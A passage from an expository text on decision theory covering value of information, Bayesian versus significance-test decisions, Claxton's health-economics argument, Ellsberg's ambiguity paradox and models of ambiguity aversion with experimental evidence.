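| Test result | Probability of the result | Probability of a fault | Expected cost of repairing | Expected cost of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.24 | 0.67 | 10 | 66.7 |
| No flag | 0.76 | 0.05 | 10 | 5.3 |

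She should repair the machine after a flag and otherwise leave it alone. This rule, "follow the test", has an average cost of 0.24 × 10 + 0.76 × 5.26 = 6.4, the same figure she got by averaging Wald's risks over the two states. Without the test, her best act would be to repair, at a cost of 10. The test is therefore worth 3.6 to her, and she should not run it if it costs more.

Raiffa and Schlaifer called this kind of reasoning preposterior analysis, because the decision maker considers all the posteriors she might have before she has any of them. Imagining a perfect test gives a quick upper limit on the value of information. With such a test, she would repair only faulty machines, at an average cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 instead of 10, so perfect information is worth 8. *The Value of Information*, a textbook chapter, recommends this figure as a benchmark, since no source of information that costs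 more can be worth buying.

The value of a test depends on what she believes beforehand. It is highest, at 6.3, when she puts the probability of a fault at 0.1, where she would otherwise be indifferent between repairing the machine and leaving it alone. If she puts the probability at 0.5, the test is worthless because she would repair the machine whatever the result. Even if the test flagged no fault, the probability would fall only to 0.18, which is still high enough to justify a repair.

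She can use the same calculation to decide when to stop testing. If the first run flags the machine, a second, independent run is worth nothing, because she would repair the machine even if the second run did not flag it. If the first run does not flag it, a second run is worth about 2.8. Wald's sequential rule of stopping at the first flag thus follows from her beliefs and costs.

Free information never has a negative expected value for a Bayesian decision maker. *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (2023) proves this for squared-error losses and data that fall into categories, but it holds more generally because she can still do whatever she would have done without the data. Choosing the best act for each possible result therefore cannot raise her expected loss. This is true only on average, and no single result guarantees her a good outcome. For example,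 a machine that the test did not flag is faulty one time in thirteen.

### Choosing a rule or choosing an act

Wald's statistician chooses a rule before she sees the data, while the owner in the last calculation waited for the result and then chose an act. Schlaifer wanted to teach only the second approach, and Raiffa recalls that getting him to look at problems in the first way was as far towards the classical school as he could push him. The two approaches lead to the same choices for someone who maximises expected utility. The table divides the average cost of following the test into its four parts, each a probability multiplied by a cost.

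| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | 5.6 |
| Sound | 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 | 0.72 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 |

Adding along the rows first gives Wald's risks, 28 and 1, weighted by the prior probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Adding down the columns first gives the posterior expected costs, 10 and 5.26, weighted by the probabilities of the two results. The total has to be the same either way.

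She can also wait for the result before choosing what to do. Her choice after a flag affects only the first column and her choice without one affects only the second, so she minimises the total by minimising each column separately. Once she has seen the result, she needs to minimise only the column that applies, and she never has to work out what she would have done with data that did not occur.

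An owner who minimises her worst-case regret has no such guarantee. Under the rule she would choose in advance, she always repairs after a flag and leaves the machine alone with probability 10/27 if there is none. If she instead waits for the result and then applies minimax regret to the two acts, she leaves the machine alone with probability 1/10, because leaving it alone has a regret of 90 if it is faulty and repairing has a regret of 10 if it is sound. This probability is the same whatever the test showed, because she has no prior for the result to change.

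Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, showed that the two ways of choosing agree exactly when the solution to the remaining part of a problem does not depend on the larger problem it belongs to. This result covers any decision-maker, including one without probabilities or utilities. Their conditions for agreement include a complete and transitive ranking of the options and a form of the sure-thing principle, so the convenience of the Bayesian method depends on the same axioms that Allais and his successors dispute. It also depends on the premise that the owner's probabilities after the test will be the ones she now plans to have.

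### A threshold that moves

In 2024 the statistician Andrew Gelman and the psychologist Daniël Lakens disagreed about whether Bayesian decisions differ from significance tests. In *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05*, Lakens (2024) reviewed 43 articles from a journal issue about replacing the 5 per cent threshold and found that the most common advice was still to make yes-or-no claims based on whether a statistic passed a critical value. Gelman and his co-authors had recommended basing decisions on costs, benefits and a model of the likely effects. Lakens replied that any such decision would in practice depend on a critical value, which he could convert into a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

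Gelman, in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, answered with an example. A company can adopt an innovation that costs 10,000 dollars and has an uncertain benefit. Its prior for the benefit is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100,000 dollars, which implies a probability of about two-thirds that the benefit lies within 100,000 dollars of zero. An experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the benefit with standard error s. These sums are small for the company, so its utility is linear in money.

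The normal prior is conjugate, and the posterior mean is the estimate shrunk towards zero:

posterior mean = estimate ÷ (1 + (s ÷ 100,000)²).

The company should adopt the innovation if this exceeds 10,000 dollars, that is, if the estimate exceeds 10,000 × (1 + (s ÷ 100,000)²). The table compares this threshold with the common rule that an estimate must be at least two standard errors above zero. The first row and the last column extend Gelman's example.

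| Standard error | Bayesian threshold | Two-standard-error threshold | One-sided p-value at the Bayesian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,025 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 20,000 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 0.42 |

Lakens is right that every row has a p-value, but that p-value changes with the precision of the experiment and would also change with the cost or the prior. Because the significance level would depend on all three, a researcher could not announce one in advance as a standard for every study.

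The difference between the two rules can be expensive. If the standard error is 100,000 and the estimate is 150,000, the posterior mean is 75,000 dollars and the company expects to gain 65,000 by adopting. There is an 18 per cent chance that the innovation will not cover its cost, but a risk-neutral company should still adopt it. Under the significance rule the company would reject it, because the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above zero. Before the experiment, the expected gain under the company's prior is about 23,500 dollars with the Bayesian rule and about 9,600 with the two-standard-error rule. Perfect information would be worth about 35,100, so even this noisy experiment provides two thirds of the most the company could expect to gain from research.

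As the prior standard deviation grows without limit, the prior becomes flat, treating all possible benefits alike, and the shrinkage disappears. The rule is then to adopt whenever the estimate exceeds 10,000 dollars, whatever its standard error, so a flat prior does not restore the significance test.

Gelman did find a loss function that makes Lakens right. Suppose that the company loses L₁ if it adopts an innovation with a negative benefit and L₂ if it rejects one with a positive benefit, however large or small the benefit is. It should then adopt when the posterior probability of a positive benefit exceeds L₁ ÷ (L₁ + L₂). With a flat prior, that probability is Φ(estimate ÷ s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The rule is therefore

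estimate ÷ s > Φ⁻¹(L₁ ÷ (L₁ + L₂)).

This line in Gelman's post omits Φ⁻¹, the inverse function that turns a probability into a number of standard errors. If wrongly adopting is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting, the ratio is 0.95 and the correct threshold is 1.64 standard errors, the usual one-sided 5 per cent test. The printed line gives 0.95 standard errors. The omission does not affect his argument, because the corrected rule is still a fixed p-value threshold.

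This is the loss that Armstrong and colleagues use to present hypothesis tests as decisions. Gelman objected that it treats a gain of a billion dollars like a gain of 50 cents, which no company or hospital would do. Lakens replied that Neyman and Pearson had asked researchers in 1933 to balance the two types of error according to their consequences, and that physicists had followed this advice when they adopted a very strict threshold for new particles. Gelman answered that he meant costs in dollars and lives, which neither type of error measures. Coles (2019) recounts an earlier round of the argument, in which some researchers proposed a general threshold of 0.005 and Lakens and his colleagues wanted each researcher to justify their own.

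The two are partly addressing different problems. Lakens thinks that decisions whose possible losses are known are rare in basic science, where the question is how a community can produce reliable claims. A shared threshold that nobody can adjust after the fact is clearly useful there. When somebody must make a choice that affects money or health, his equivalence fails.

### Choosing a treatment

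The health economist Karl Claxton had made the same point about medicine in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). He argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, meaning the value of the health gained minus the cost, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. The service cannot suspend judgement as a scientist can, because patients will receive some treatment in the meantime, and keeping the old one is also a choice.

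Suppose a new treatment has an estimated net benefit of 200 pounds per patient over the old one, with a standard error of 200, and that 10,000 patients will need treatment. With a flat prior, the posterior for the benefit is normal with mean 200 and standard deviation 200. The one-sided p-value is 0.16, so someone relying on a conventional significance test would keep the old treatment. The expected cost of doing so is 2 million pounds.

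In Claxton's approach, uncertainty still matters for a separate decision, whether to pay for more research. There is a 16 per cent chance that the new treatment is worse. Weighting each possible loss by its probability gives an average loss of about 17 pounds per patient, so perfect information would be worth about 167,000 pounds in total. A trial that costs more than that is not worth running for these patients, while a cheaper one may be. REF's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, an account of the work at York prepared for Britain's assessment of university research, reports that American bodies commissioned York to explain how such calculations could be used to set priorities for comparing treatments.

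Claxton's rule assumes that the service can reverse its decision at no cost. If the new treatment requires 1.5 million pounds of unrecoverable spending on training and equipment, adopting it now has an expected gain of only 500,000 pounds. Suppose that a study could settle the question while 2,000 of the patients receive the old treatment. The service would then spend the money only if the treatment proved good enough, and its expected gain would be about 690,000 pounds before paying for the study, so waiting is better. Without the set-up cost, waiting would reduce the expected gain from 2 million pounds to about 1.73 million. How much caution is justified therefore depends on what the service could not undo, and the calculation uses no significance level.

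A harder objection is that a manufacturer who knows that any positive estimate will do has a reason to run several small trials and submit the best one. A fixed significance level makes this more difficult, and Gelman concedes that Bayesian decision analysis has "lots of knobs you can turn" and so more ways to cheat. In *More on p-values etc etc etc*, he responds to a warning about "poisoned priors" in medical research by asking analysts to justify every part of their work openly, including the data model and the costs. That helps only if someone can check those justifications. A regulator who expects manipulation may do better to announce a rule in advance, and she can choose the rule by expected utility, taking into account how manufacturers will respond.

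The analysis may also underestimate uncertainty, which Stevenson, Tappenden and Squires warn can happen in studies of drug funding. This distorts the estimated value of research more than the choice of treatment, because a posterior that is too narrow may have the right mean and still make further evidence look worthless. Griffin's York thesis, *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies* (2010), examines why and how such uncertainty should enter these evaluations. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* is a statistician's discussion of Claxton's paper, which is still "notorious" among the statistician's colleagues.

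### What the average leaves out

Bayesian decision analysis averages over states of the world but takes the utility function as given. A person may also be unsure of her utility function. She may not know whether 40 dollars is worth a 0.5 or a 0.7 chance of 100 dollars to her, and give each answer a probability of one half. She could average over the two utility functions as well, but the result would depend on the arbitrary scale chosen for each.

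If 0 dollars has utility 0 and 100 dollars has utility 1, the average utility of 40 dollars is 0.6, so she should prefer 40 dollars to a 0.59 chance of 100. If we instead keep 0 dollars at 0 and give 40 dollars utility 1, then 100 dollars has a utility of 2 or 1.43, which averages 1.71. A 0.59 chance of 100 dollars is then worth 1.01, so she should prefer the gamble. Both scales correctly represent her possible preferences, because the 1944 theorem fixes utilities only up to a zero and a unit. It doesn't determine how the units of two utility functions compare.

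In many problems the decision maker doesn't need an exact answer. Jessica Hullman, in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, suggests examining a whole class of utility functions when nobody knows the right one. The machine's owner, for example, may be unsure what a breakdown would cost. Following the test is her best rule at any cost between 15 and 190, so she doesn't need to decide whether it is 80 or 120. But if two partners in the firm put the cost at 120 and 250, the analysis shows them exactly where they disagree without resolving the disagreement.

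The analysis also depends on which acts it includes. Suppose again that the owner could return the machine to its maker, at a cost of 4 if it is faulty and 60 if it is sound. Returning it has the lowest expected cost once the probability of a fault exceeds 0.89, which happens after two flags. Adding this option raises the value of a second run of the test after a first flag from nothing to about 1.5. An analyst who overlooked the option would calculate correctly but advise the owner to stop testing too early.

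Raiffa and Schlaifer came to regard their own four-move tree as too narrow. Around 1961 Raiffa advised Jack Grayson, a doctoral student studying how independent oil prospectors decide where to drill. An exploratory well gathers information and may also strike oil, so it belongs to both move 1 and move 3. Prospectors can also form syndicates to share the risk. Many business problems involved several uncertainties and had no sample to draw on, so only a manager's judgement could address them. Raiffa and Schlaifer put aside a nearly finished textbook of about 900 pages, which was not published until 1995, and Raiffa began to call his subject decision analysis. He told Fienberg that he would rather be called a subjectivist than a Bayesian, since many of these problems require subjective probabilities but not Bayes' rule.

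The most serious omissions are possibilities that nobody has thought of. The average covers only the values of θ on the decision-maker's list, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Suppose the second coin, which she believes lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, keeps alternating between heads and tails, starting with heads. After each head, heads are one ahead, so she gives another head a probability of 0.68, but the next toss is always tails. After each tail, the counts are equal and she is back where she began. Even after a thousand tosses she will not have learned that the coin alternates, although the pattern is obvious after ten.

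She could reserve some probability for "something else", but she would then need to know how probable the data are if something else is true, and she has no model for calculating that. Christopher Tong, a statistician who commented on Lakens's post, argues that neither p-values nor Bayesian measures of evidence quantify this kind of uncertainty, and that most research is too exploratory for formal inference.

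Gelman's remedy is to check the model from outside the calculation. He fits a model, simulates data from it, compares them with the real data, and changes the model if they differ in some important way. He recalls a 1991 conference where Bayesians told him that they didn't need to check their models because the models were subjective, which he thought was all the more reason to check them. He also admits that his practice is not fully coherent, because asking whether the data differ from a model by more than chance would explain is close to a significance test. A strict follower of Savage would not need such a check, having listed every possibility at the start.

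## Ambiguity: decisions that do not average over one probability, since 1961

Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on one of unknown bias, even if they give heads a probability of one half for both. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described similar choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. Economists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty in which the decision-maker has no single probability she is willing to act on.

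### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A woman draws one ball. She can make four bets, with the 100-dollar prizes used by EconPort, an economics teaching site.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

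Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each time they take the bet whose odds they know, one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". But if the woman has probabilities for the colours and prefers a better chance of winning, then

red over black: P(red) > P(black);

"black or yellow" over "red or yellow": P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red).

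These contradict each other whatever she believes about the urn. Her utility for money makes no difference either, since there are only two prizes. The rule that squares the chances could accommodate Allais's choices but not hers, because it also favours the better chance of winning. Ellsberg concluded in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that such people do not maximise expected utility "in terms of any probabilities whatever". Yet he found their behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple rule could describe it.

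The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, P2. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and black both pay nothing, and the two combined bets both pay 100 dollars. Only this shared payoff changes between the two choices, so by P2 it should not affect her preference. It does affect it because adding a prize on yellow makes the odds known for the bet on black and unknown for the bet on red.

### Judging by the worst prior

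Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, replaced the single prior with a set of priors C. The value of an act f is its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + …

The decision-maker then chooses the act with the highest minimum expected utility, so the rule is called maxmin expected utility. Suppose winning has utility 1, losing has utility 0, and the woman's set contains every possible proportion of black balls.

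| Bet | Expected utility across the set | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

She makes both of Ellsberg's choices. She values a bet on black using a prior in which the urn has no black balls and a bet on "red or yellow" using one in which it has 60 black balls, so no single prior would give both values.

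Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in Anscombe and Aumann's framework of horse races and roulette wheels. They kept the axioms on ordering, continuity and monotonicity but weakened independence to certainty independence, under which mixing two acts with the same third act preserves the preference between them if the third act gives the same thing in every state. Another axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if the decision maker likes two acts equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. These axioms yield a unique set of priors, as Savage's yield a unique prior.

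The reason for weakening independence is that mixtures can hedge. Suppose the woman tosses a fair coin and bets on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If there are b black balls, her chance of winning is

½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3,

whatever b is. Bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 to her, but an even mixture of them is worth 1/3. Raiffa used this kind of coin toss against Ellsberg in 1961. If she can remove the ambiguity for free by tossing a coin, why should she pay to avoid it?

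Whether the hedge works depends on when she tosses the coin. If she draws the ball first, the toss gives her an even chance of winning whether the ball is black or yellow, so the hedge works. If she tosses first, she is left with a bet on one colour, which is again worth 0 to her. Anscombe and Aumann assumed that the order does not matter, but someone who uses the maxmin rule at each stage must reject this assumption. In *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013) treat the randomisation as an action that she chooses, as a player does in a game. They argue that a taste for hedging could explain why people often seem to choose at random.

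The set of priors need not be this wide. If the woman considers only proportions of black between 1/4 and 5/12, a bet on black is worth 0.25 and "red or yellow" about 0.58, and she still makes Ellsberg's choices. With the widest set, she would rather have a 1 per cent chance of the prize than a bet on black, which seems too cautious. The theory does not explain where the set comes from. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, note that the set's size reflects how little she knows and how cautious she is, so an observer cannot easily separate the two.

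In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini proposed a softer version of maxmin, called "variational" preferences. A person with these preferences considers every prior but adds a penalty to the expected utility under implausible ones, so that they determine the minimum less often. Suppose the penalty for a proportion b of black balls is 3(b − 1/3)². A bet on black with a prize of utility 1 is then worth the minimum of b + 3(b − 1/3)², which is 0.25, a quarter less than the bet on red. If the prize has a utility of only 0.1, the bet on black is worth 0.0325 against 0.0333 for red, or 2.5 per cent less. The percentage gap shrinks as the stakes fall, whereas under maxmin it is the same at any stakes.

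### Bending the average

Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published another approach in 2005, the smooth model, which keeps probabilities at both levels. The decision-maker has a prior μ over the possible values of θ, the unknown quantity. She works out the expected utility of an act for each θ, applies a function φ to it, and only then averages:

V(a) = Σθ μ(θ) × φ( Σy P(y | θ, a) × u(y) ).

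Without φ, this is the double average that a Bayesian uses, and the two sums can be merged into one over the predictive distribution. With a curved φ between them, the sums can't be merged, so the predictive probabilities of the outcomes no longer determine the value of the act.

Consider a bet that pays 1 if a coin lands heads, where the coin's bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and utility equals the payment. If φ is the square root, the average is

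½ × √0.2 + ½ × √0.8 = 0.67.

A bet with a known chance p of winning scores √p, so the unknown coin, which scores 0.67, is worth as much as a known chance of 0.67² = 0.45. The woman therefore prefers a fair coin, which is worth 0.5. If φ is a straight line, the unknown coin is also worth 0.5 and she is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ(x) = −1/x, which bends more sharply than the square root, the unknown coin is worth 0.32. As φ bends still more, the coin's value approaches 0.2, the maxmin value.

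The model also fits Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that none of the 60 balls is black and that all of them are. With the square root as φ, a bet on black is worth 0.17 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 0.62. These are less than the values of the corresponding bets with known chances, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Unlike maxmin, the model separates her beliefs, represented by μ, from her attitude to not knowing the probabilities, represented by φ.

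A drawback of the smooth model is that φ depends on the scale of utility. If we set the utility of losing to 1 and of winning to 2, which changes nothing in the 1944 theory, and keep the square root, the unknown coin is worth a known chance of 0.485 instead of 0.45. An analyst must therefore change φ whenever she changes the zero or unit of utility. *Ever since Ellsberg* gives this dependence as the main reason the smooth model is hard to test on data.

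It is also unclear when φ should apply. Suppose a referee picks the coin by a fair draw from two coins with known biases. All the odds are then objective, and there seems to be no reason to treat the two stages of the gamble differently. Someone who still prefers the fair coin is failing to reduce a compound lottery to a single probability, which looks more like an arithmetic mistake than caution about the unknown. Experimenters have therefore asked whether the people who do this are the same people who avoid bets with unknown odds.

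### Experiments on compound lotteries and ambiguity

In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) offered 142 students bets on four urns, each containing ten balls that could be red or black. The students chose which colour to bet on for each urn.

- The even urn had five balls of each colour.
- The ambiguous urn had an unknown mixture.
- For the random urn, a ticket drawn from eleven, numbered 0 to 10, fixed the number of red balls.
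- The all-or-nothing urn was equally likely to hold ten red balls or ten black ones.

Every urn except the ambiguous one gives a one-half chance of winning. Halevy asked each student for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer generated a random offer, and the student sold if the offer was above that price, which gives people a reason to state their true price. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 students and 20 for the other 38. In the 20-dollar group, the average prices were 8.37 dollars for the even urn, 6.66 for the ambiguous one, 7.25 for the random one and 7.74 for the all-or-nothing one.

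Halevy counted a student as collapsing compound lotteries if she gave the three urns with objective odds the same price, and as neutral to ambiguity if she gave the even and ambiguous urns the same price. Of the 23 students who collapsed compound lotteries, 22 were neutral. Of the 119 who did not, only six were. He concluded that a theory of ambiguity aversion should also explain the failure to collapse lotteries. But 17 of the 22 had priced every bet at half the prize, which is an obvious number to pick. The association survived when he left them out, but only six students who collapsed compound lotteries then remained.

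He could also use the prices to compare theories. The table gives the value of a bet on each urn with known odds for three kinds of people: one who collapses lotteries, one who follows the smooth model with a square root even when the odds are objective, and one who squares the chances separately at each stage. The economist Uzi Segal proposed the last kind of theory in 1987.

| | Even urn | Random urn | All-or-nothing urn |
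|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses lotteries | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smooth model, square root | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Squares chances at each stage | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Halevy classified 58 students as following the smooth pattern and 58 as following Segal's. The even split is approximate, because a third of all the students had rankings that matched neither pattern exactly, and he assigned them to the closer one. Only one student collapsed lotteries and still disliked the ambiguous urn, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's original version of maxmin requires.

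Later experiments found a weaker link. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, ran a similar test on 115 students in France, 75 of them from an elite engineering school, with a 50-euro prize. They had a student fill the ambiguous urn by blindly drawing two balls from a bag of twelve, so not even the experimenter knew what the urn contained.

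| Students who | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| collapse lotteries and are neutral to ambiguity | 22 | 13 |
| collapse lotteries but are not neutral | 1 | 4 |
| do not collapse lotteries but are neutral | 6 | 17 |
| do neither | 113 | 81 |

More than half of the students in France who were neutral to ambiguity failed to reduce compound lotteries to single probabilities. The four students who did reduce them and were still averse to ambiguity were all engineers. Engineers were also neutral less often than the other students, 20 per cent compared with 37.5 per cent. If aversion to ambiguity were just bad arithmetic, we would expect engineers to be neutral more often. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment on students and policy makers, found that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound uncertainty are much more closely related when the first-stage odds are subjective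 than when they are objective.

These studies only measure correlations. In *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024) changed people's ability to do the arithmetic by teaching 65 students in Hamburg to collapse compound lotteries into single-stage ones. They taught 65 others some Dutch grammar. They then measured what known chance of winning each student considered as good as a bet on an uncertain event, and did the same for the opposite event. For a neutral student, the two chances add up to 100 per cent. If each is 39 per cent, the shortfall of 22 points measures the student's aversion.

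| Average shortfall, in points | Dutch grammar | Compound lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Compound lottery with equal odds for each mixture | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Compound lottery with unequal odds | 13.9 | 4.3 |
| Envelope with an unknown mixture of colours | 22.2 | 17.8 |
| Price of a stock in Hong Kong | 26.2 | 21.4 |

The lesson nearly eliminated the dislike of compound lotteries but had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on aversion to ambiguity. Among the students of Dutch, aversion to the unknown envelope correlated at 0.64 with aversion to compound lotteries with equal odds, and after the lesson on lotteries the correlation was about zero. Wu and colleagues infer that people who cannot work out a compound lottery dislike it because they treat its odds as unknown, which would reverse Halevy's explanation.

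There is strong evidence that some aversion to ambiguity remains even when people do the arithmetic well. The predicted shortfall for a student who has fully mastered the method is 15 points, with a standard error of 5. The evidence that arithmetic has no effect is weaker, because the estimated effect of full mastery is a reduction of 12 points, with a standard error of 11.

Stated prices for a few urns reveal little about how much ambiguity matters when people can adjust their exposure to it. *Ever since Ellsberg* (November 2026) uses data from 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each paying out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. A participant could avoid ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two uncertain securities. She acted like Ellsberg's bettors if she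 bought more of the security with known odds than of the cheaper uncertain one, and did so again after the two uncertain prices were swapped. With a single prior, these purchases would require both unknown probabilities to be below 1/3, which is impossible because they add up to 2/3.

The test scores each person by the share of the budget that remains after allowing for her inconsistencies with a theory. If a theory fits when the score is above 0.9, meaning that she wasted less than a tenth of her budget, then expected utility with equal probabilities fits 28.6 per cent of the subjects and the broad class of theories with several priors fits 68.2 per cent. Part of that gap is due to people who use equal probabilities but violate independence, as in Allais's paradox. A theory that allows this behaviour fits 44.8 per cent of subjects better than a common model that weights the best and worst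 priors, while the model with several priors fits 42.9 per cent better. The best-fitting weights imply only mild aversion to ambiguity on average. Overall, behaviour was about as consistent with expected utility here as in a twin experiment where people knew all three probabilities.

People can mishandle unknown payoffs as well as unknown odds. *An experiment on outcome uncertainty* (Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 per cent of choices fitted expected utility. The other 40 per cent fitted a rule in which people replace an uncertain payoff with a point estimate before calculating utility, the same shortcut that gave the wrong probability of two heads. Subjects were also more optimistic about ambiguous payoffs than about compound lotteries, the reverse of Ellsberg's pattern. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl,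 Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026) provides 4,486 urn decisions from 246 participant records, which will let others compare the models on the same choices.

### Wald's models with Savage's prior

In Savage's theory, a state settles everything that matters, such as whether the coin lands heads, whereas in Wald's it is the unknown probability distribution that generates the data, such as whether the coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8. In 2013 Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Luigi Montrucchio combined the two kinds of state in a model they called classical subjective expected utility.

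The decision-maker starts with a set M of probability models, which she takes as given information about how the world works. Her preferences satisfy Savage's postulates and also respect M, so that if every model makes one event at least as probable as another, she is at least as willing to bet on it. It follows that she has a prior μ over the models and values an act f at

V(f) = Σm μ(m) × [ Σs m(s) × u(f(s)) ].

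The inner average uses probabilities that a frequentist would accept, and the outer one uses the decision-maker's degrees of belief. If M contains a single model, μ has no effect and the formula reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility with known odds. With several models, she chooses as one of Savage's decision-makers would if his probabilities were the averages of the models' probabilities.

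Whether her bets reveal μ depends on M and on what she can bet on. Suppose M contains three coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If she can bet on only one toss, a prior split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to the same choices as certainty that the coin is fair. Bets on two tosses distinguish these priors, because two heads are more probable under the split prior. In general, μ is unique if the models are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The three coins meet this condition with two tosses but not with one.

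The same set M can serve each of the rival rules. With biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and equal priors where the rule uses them, a bet on heads is worth:

| Rule | Prior over models | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin over the models | none | 0.20 |
| Smooth model with a square root | yes | 0.45 |
| Classical subjective expected utility | yes | 0.50 |

The 2013 model therefore does not accommodate Ellsberg's choices. It shows that a person can accept Wald's description of the problem and still be a Bayesian, and that aversion to ambiguity enters only when she stops averaging expected utility linearly across the models. None of these rules protects her if the true model lies outside M, as with the coin that alternates between heads and tails. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, with the economist Lars Peter Hansen, have since proposed a rule that also covers distributions outside M and penalises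 them by their distance from M.

Bariletto and colleagues apply these rules to machine learning, where a program adjusts its parameters to reduce its average loss on a sample. Treating the sample as the true distribution ignores uncertainty about that distribution. A Bayesian alternative uses a Dirichlet process, which is a prior over whole distributions. With a prior weight of 10 and 90 observations, the program minimises an average loss that puts 90 per cent of the weight on the data and 10 per cent on the prior guess, which is ordinary expected utility. Distributionally robust optimisation, a widespread method, instead minimises the worst average loss over a set of plausible distributions, which corresponds to maxmin.

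Their own method corresponds to the smooth model. Suppose that two distributions are equally plausible. One setting of the parameters has average losses of 1 and 3 under them, and another has an average loss of 2.1 under both. The plain average favours the first setting, with 2 against 2.1. Squaring the losses before averaging favours the second, with 4.41 against 5. In their simulations and tests on real data, the method gave accurate and stable predictions. An engineer can use it for this reason without deciding whether aversion to ambiguity is rational.

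### Must a rational person have a prior?

According to Gilboa's *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014), most economic theorists who accept non-Bayesian models as descriptions of behaviour still think that rationality requires a prior. Gilboa rejects this view. He calls a decision irrational for a person if she would be embarrassed by an analysis of it that she could have made at the time. People are usually embarrassed to learn that their choices flip when a question is reworded, but not that they fail to play chess perfectly, although perfect play is a matter of pure logic. Gilboa admits that on this definition someone too dull to see the point of an axiom may count as rational when he breaks it.

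Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler have argued that adopting an arbitrary prior can be less rational than having none. Savage's postulates require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but not her beliefs to fit the evidence. A bettor who is certain, for no reason, that a particular horse will win can satisfy all of them. When the evidence does not support any particular probability, she can satisfy the postulates only by making one up. A merchant who knows nothing about a new route could assign a uniform prior to the loss rate or to its square, and the two priors would give different probabilities. It is hard to see why rationality should require him to pick one and act as if he knew it was correct.

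Gilboa also offers a test of whether a judgement is objective, which is whether one would bet on strangers making the same judgement. Two people may both guess that a room is ten metres wide, but they would bet on ten strangers giving the same answer only if a measuring tape lay along the wall. Strangers who know the urn's contents will agree that red has a chance of one third, but they will probably disagree about a horse race. In 2010 Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler built a model on a related distinction. A person can convince others that one act is better than another if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in her set. This leaves many pairs of acts unranked, and when she has to choose between those, she uses maxmin.

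Bayesians reply that a decision maker who refuses to name a probability still has to act. Each of Ellsberg's choices, taken alone, is compatible with some prior, so this refusal does not by itself make her choice more modest. Problems arise when she makes several choices, particularly if she learns something in between.

Suppose the woman at the urn will win 100 dollars if the ball is yellow, and may add either red or black as a second winning colour. If she chooses now, she adds black, because her worst-case chance of winning is 2/3 with "black or yellow" and only 1/3 with "red or yellow". But suppose a friend who has seen the ball offers to tell her first, for free, whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she updates each prior in her set by Bayes' rule. The probability of red then lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3, so, judging by the worst case, she picks red. Accepting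 the information therefore leaves her with "red or yellow". If she foresees this, she will refuse the information, and would even give up some of her chance of winning to avoid it, which a Bayesian would never do.

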